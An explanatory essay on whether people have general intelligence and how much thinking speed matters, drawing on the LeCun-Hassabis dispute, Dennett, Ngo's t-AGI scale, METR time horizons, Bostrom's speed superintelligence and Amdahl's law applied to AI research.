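In December 2025 two prominent AI researchers argued in public over much the same question, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He said people are highly specialised and their belief that they are general is "simply an illusion". His example was chess, which he said people play badly because they lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

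Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he called brains approximate Turing machines, and said that such a system is in theory "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory". He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

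Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors answered at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment, and they take Hassabis's general intelligence to be the ability to adapt to any computable task, given time and resources. They deny that people have either. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they do not think is obvious, people with "finite memory, finite time, and finite attention" can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess by human standards, but that a program that beats him easily is no longer hard to write.

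The claim about the sliver is true. A rule that gives an arbitrary yes or no for every combination of 50 yes-or-no inputs takes 2⁵⁰ bits to store, or about 10¹⁵, roughly one for every synapse in the brain. Even a silicon reference device with one bit per atom could store such a rule for only 84 inputs. Nearly all possible rules are beyond any physical machine, so this argument doesn't separate people from computers. The chess argument does separate them, but LeCun's explanation concerns total work and memory at least as much as sequential speed, because a machine can examine many branches of the tree of moves in parallel.

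LeCun and Hassabis agree on most of the facts, including that limited time and memory keep people from playing perfect chess. Hassabis treats those limits as conditions an intelligence works under, while LeCun treats them as part of the intelligence itself.

Each side can find support in the history of computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited computing power could play perfectly, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. *Mechanical Turk (example)*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, uses this 47-year gap to show how far a solution in principle can be from one that runs on real hardware. It adds that someone who can't describe a solution even with unlimited computing power is confused about what the problem requires.

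### What to hold fixed

Much of the dispute goes away once both sides say what the person may use. Here is how far someone would get with the processor core's hour of steps:

| What the person has | How far they get |
|---|---|
| One hour and no tools | 3,600 steps |
| Pencil, paper and unlimited time | The whole run, after 630,000 years |
| One hour and a laptop | The whole run, but the laptop takes the steps |

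LeCun has in mind conditions like those in the top row, and Hassabis's phrase "given enough time and memory" describes the middle row. Deutsch also starts from the middle row, but his claim that people can catch up with any faster thinker relies on technology like that in the bottom row.

The job would require more than unlimited time. It would take a relay of about 8,000 people, each working for 80 years, so no one person would follow the whole run. If they made one mistake in every 10,000 steps, they would pass on two billion mistakes in total. If the program used 16 gigabytes of memory, the notes would fill about five million pages at 3,000 characters each, and finding the right page would often take much longer than a second.

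Holding the volume fixed does not fully settle the dispute. A brain with a few grams of tissue replaced by a processor chip would still be within the limits of the reference device, and it could run all 2 × 10¹³ steps in the hour.

However, a chip or a laptop doesn't help when the person has to judge each result before choosing the next step, so Deutsch's argument requires technology that speeds up the thinking itself.

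### Dennett's slow twin

Dennett (1987) argued in *Fast Thinking* that having a mind depends partly on speed. He was answering the philosopher John Searle, who had imagined a man in a room replying to questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding a word. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for a mind. Dennett thought the right program could be enough if it ran fast enough.

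If the man in the room followed the rules of a large language model at one operation a second, he would take between 3,000 and 30,000 years to choose one token, because each token requires 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations.

Dennett imagines two machines running the same program, one of them a million times slower and perhaps made of beer cans and string. Both compute the same function, but only the fast machine can guide a body through the real world. He says we may call the fast one "literally a mind" and decline to call the slow one that. In his view, speed matters relative to the surroundings, and nothing mysterious happens above a certain speed. In a universe where important events unfolded a hundred times more slowly, a mind could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing.

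He makes the same point with an imagined brain in a two-dimensional world. Its wires couldn't cross, so signals would have to take turns at each junction, like cars at traffic lights. Such a brain could compute anything ours can, but too slowly to cope with events in our world.

Dennett bet that only an organic brain would ever be fast enough to control a robot as clever as C-3PO in *Star Wars*. His first reason was an estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, 100,000 times more than the parallel computers of the day. A single graphics processor now performs about 10¹⁵ simple operations per second. His other reason was a speculation, which he called inconclusive, that molecules inside each neuron do much of the computing.

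Robots are also catching up. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for the previous model. That falls short of a capable humanoid robot, but the bet looks much worse than it did in 1987.

The argument about relative speed doesn't depend on the bet, but it oddly implies that people could stop counting as minds without any change inside their heads. If machines a million times faster than people came to set the pace of events, people would be the slow twins, and by Dennett's standard they would no longer be minds for practical purposes. His standard seems to measure how well a thinker fits its surroundings. Dennett comes close to this worry when he asks whether certain patients with Parkinson's disease are demented or only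 slowed down, and remarks that the condition is just as crippling either way.

### Rating machines by human time

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, calls a system a t-AGI (an artificial general intelligence for tasks of length t) if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A 1-second AGI has to recognise objects and judge whether sentences are grammatical. A 1-hour AGI has to sit exams, write short articles and give legal opinions, and a 1-month AGI has to found a startup or write a new operating system. A 1-year AGI has to beat people at basically everything, since people can usually break longer projects into parts. Ngo also applies the scale to groups, and usually thinks of superintelligence as a system that outperforms all eight billion people working together for a year.

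Ngo confirmed in a reply to a commenter that his scale compares what AI systems can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a limited time. By this measure, Dennett's beer-can machine would rank as high as a fast version of the same machine. Ngo didn't think this mattered much in practice, because he expected that a system able to do a task at all could almost always do it cheaply.

A commenter objected that a time limit leaves out the thinking done beforehand. The physicist Edward Witten can answer many questions about string theory in one second, but only because he has thought about the subject for years. His quick answers draw on that earlier work, as a lookup table does, so a one-second limit is a poor measure of how many steps went into them. The commenter also doubted that all one-month tasks are alike. Summarising a 10,000-page book takes a month mostly because the book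 is long, whereas someone who spends a month designing a new kind of laser sensor builds each idea on earlier ones. Ngo still expected one-month tasks to be more alike than people would otherwise think.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has developed a similar measure. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a system completes half the time. METR excludes work that splits easily into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. A time horizon therefore roughly indicates how long a chain of dependent work a system can manage. It doesn't measure how long the system takes, which is usually several times less than a person would take.

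These horizons have grown very quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 12 hours (uncertainty range 5 to 66) for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours in May. METR considers estimates beyond that unreliable with its present tasks.

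Figures for ordinary work are much lower. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses internal data from two AI companies. It finds that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tests were more than 30 times longer in both cases. METR says its tasks are cleaner than real jobs and its timings come from people new to the project.

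Ngo's operating system example shows how awkward the comparison has become. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 had built a working prototype of one in eight days from an empty folder, coordinating more than 1,000 copies of itself. If all the copies worked throughout, that was about 22 years of machine time. A prototype is less than the large operating system Ngo probably had in mind, but the model finished in about a quarter of the month he allowed the experts, largely by working in parallel.

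One could also compare people and machines on a fixed budget instead of a fixed time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each one-percent gain in speed. Six AI models were better value than people only up to a certain budget, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. A machine that thinks much faster than a person can still be worse value if its ideas are worse or its experiments cost too much.

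### Speed superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a *speed superintelligence*, a machine that does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. His simplest example is a brain copied in software and run on fast hardware. In a passage quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024), Bostrom says that at 10,000 times human speed such a mind could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and that at a million times it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

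Bostrom also imagines a mind 10,000 times faster than ours watching a friend drop a teacup, which would seem to take several hours to reach the carpet. This estimate is a little too long, since a cup that falls 75 centimetres lands in 0.39 seconds, or about 65 minutes to such a mind. The example is still broadly right, and it shows how long the mind would have to wait for anything physical.

A million-fold speedup might just be possible in the reference device. Signals in a copy of the same size would have to travel a million times faster than in the fastest nerve fibres, or at about a third of the speed of light. A faithful copy would have to be smaller to run more than about three million times faster than a brain. Energy is a bigger problem. At the brain's efficiency, the copy's 10²² operations per second would take 20 megawatts. At Landauer's minimum, with one bit erased per operation,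 they would take only 29 watts. Such a machine may therefore be physically possible, but nobody knows how to build components that come close to that minimum.

*Superintelligence 5* (2014), a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises the two other forms of superintelligence he distinguishes. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and does best at work that divides into parts. A quality superintelligence can do things that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster at the things they can do. Bostrom thinks that any of the three forms could eventually build the others, so in the long run they could all accomplish the same tasks.

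The words "in practice" matter because a person with unlimited time could work through a quality superintelligence's program by hand. If that counts as doing what the program does, the difference between quality and speed disappears. Otherwise, Deutsch's universality has to rest on something other than the ability to run any program.

A worker ten times faster than ordinary can do ten people's jobs one after another in the time they would take working in parallel, as long as the worker can remember all ten jobs. But ten ordinary workers can't speed up a chain of dependent steps. A group may have more varied knowledge, though according to the guide, one fast mind could also try different approaches in turn. Large groups can also be slow. Bostrom remarked in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community", even though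 it solves problems that no individual can.

### When the world sets the pace

The main objection to speed superintelligence is that thinkers have to wait for experiments and for other people. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, reports the writer Kevin Kelly's view that faster thought would not speed up progress much, because progress would soon depend on slower processes. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* dismisses as absurd the idea that AI research could go from below human level to far above it within hours or days, because scientific and engineering projects don't work on such timescales. It allows that simulating researchers at high speed might change this somewhat.

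Amdahl's law makes the objection precise. Suppose a project takes a person 1,000 hours, 900 of thinking and 100 of waiting for experiments. A mind 10,000 times faster would cut the thinking to about five minutes and finish the project in just over 100 hours, about ten times faster than the person. If half the project were waiting, the faster mind would finish only about twice as fast.

The disagreement is therefore about how much of the work consists of waiting. Bostrom (2009), in the short essay *Superintelligence*, called human brain power arguably the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilisation, which implies that waiting is a small share of the work. Kelly's view implies that the share is large. Neither measured it, and it surely varies by field.

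A fast thinker can also reduce the waiting. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a web supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, suggests that the thinker might find a quicker test that is just as reliable, run many less reliable ones in parallel, or combine several tests and spend extra thought separating the results. Instead of ordering many drugs from a laboratory, it might order one bacterium with the genes to make them all. These are good replies to the claim that experiments impose a fixed delay, but they only shorten the waiting. Even a fast-growing bacterium takes about 20 minutes to divide.

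AI research is an interesting case because its experiments run on computers. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to imagine a company with the same total computing power as today's laboratories but fewer researchers and much less time to think between experiments. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should expect a company of very fast automated researchers to make much more. The argument is a useful check on consistency, but it isn't conclusive, because the first doublings of thinking time might help far more than later ones.

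Adding researchers is also not equivalent to making them faster. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that two copies of the same discovery are worth no more than one, so extra researchers help only to the extent that research can be split into different tasks and the results recombined. If progress grew as the number of researchers to the power 0.4, having fifty times as many would help about as much as making the existing ones 4.8 times faster.

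Early evidence from the companies doesn't settle the dispute. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR studied AI research at Anthropic and found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3. Amdahl's law gives a factor of two if half the work becomes almost instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, but many other combinations give the same factor. METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, though Anthropic had the analysis of bottlenecks redacted. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks, and says computing power may limit progress more as other bottlenecks disappear.

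### Which tasks gain

More sequential steps help when each step depends on the one before and the thinker, not the world, takes most of the time. The table compares adding workers with speeding up a single worker:

| Task | Ten times as many workers | One worker, ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a million separate sums | Ten times sooner | Ten times sooner |
| Finding one fact on the web | A little sooner | Up to ten times sooner |
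| Solving a time-lock puzzle | No sooner | Ten times sooner |
| Fixing a program when each repair exposes the next fault | A little sooner | Up to ten times sooner, apart from test runs |
| Growing bacteria overnight | No sooner | No sooner |

Extra steps don't help with some tasks. Once people have recognised an animal in a photograph, for example, more steps don't make the answer more correct. But a long calculation or proof gives no answer if a step is missing.

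A mind 10,000 times faster than ours could not make the other person in a conversation talk faster, so an hour would contain about as many exchanges as before. But a two-second pause before each reply would give it the equivalent of about five and a half hours of human thinking time. That would help a great deal with a chess problem and hardly at all with a reply to a greeting.
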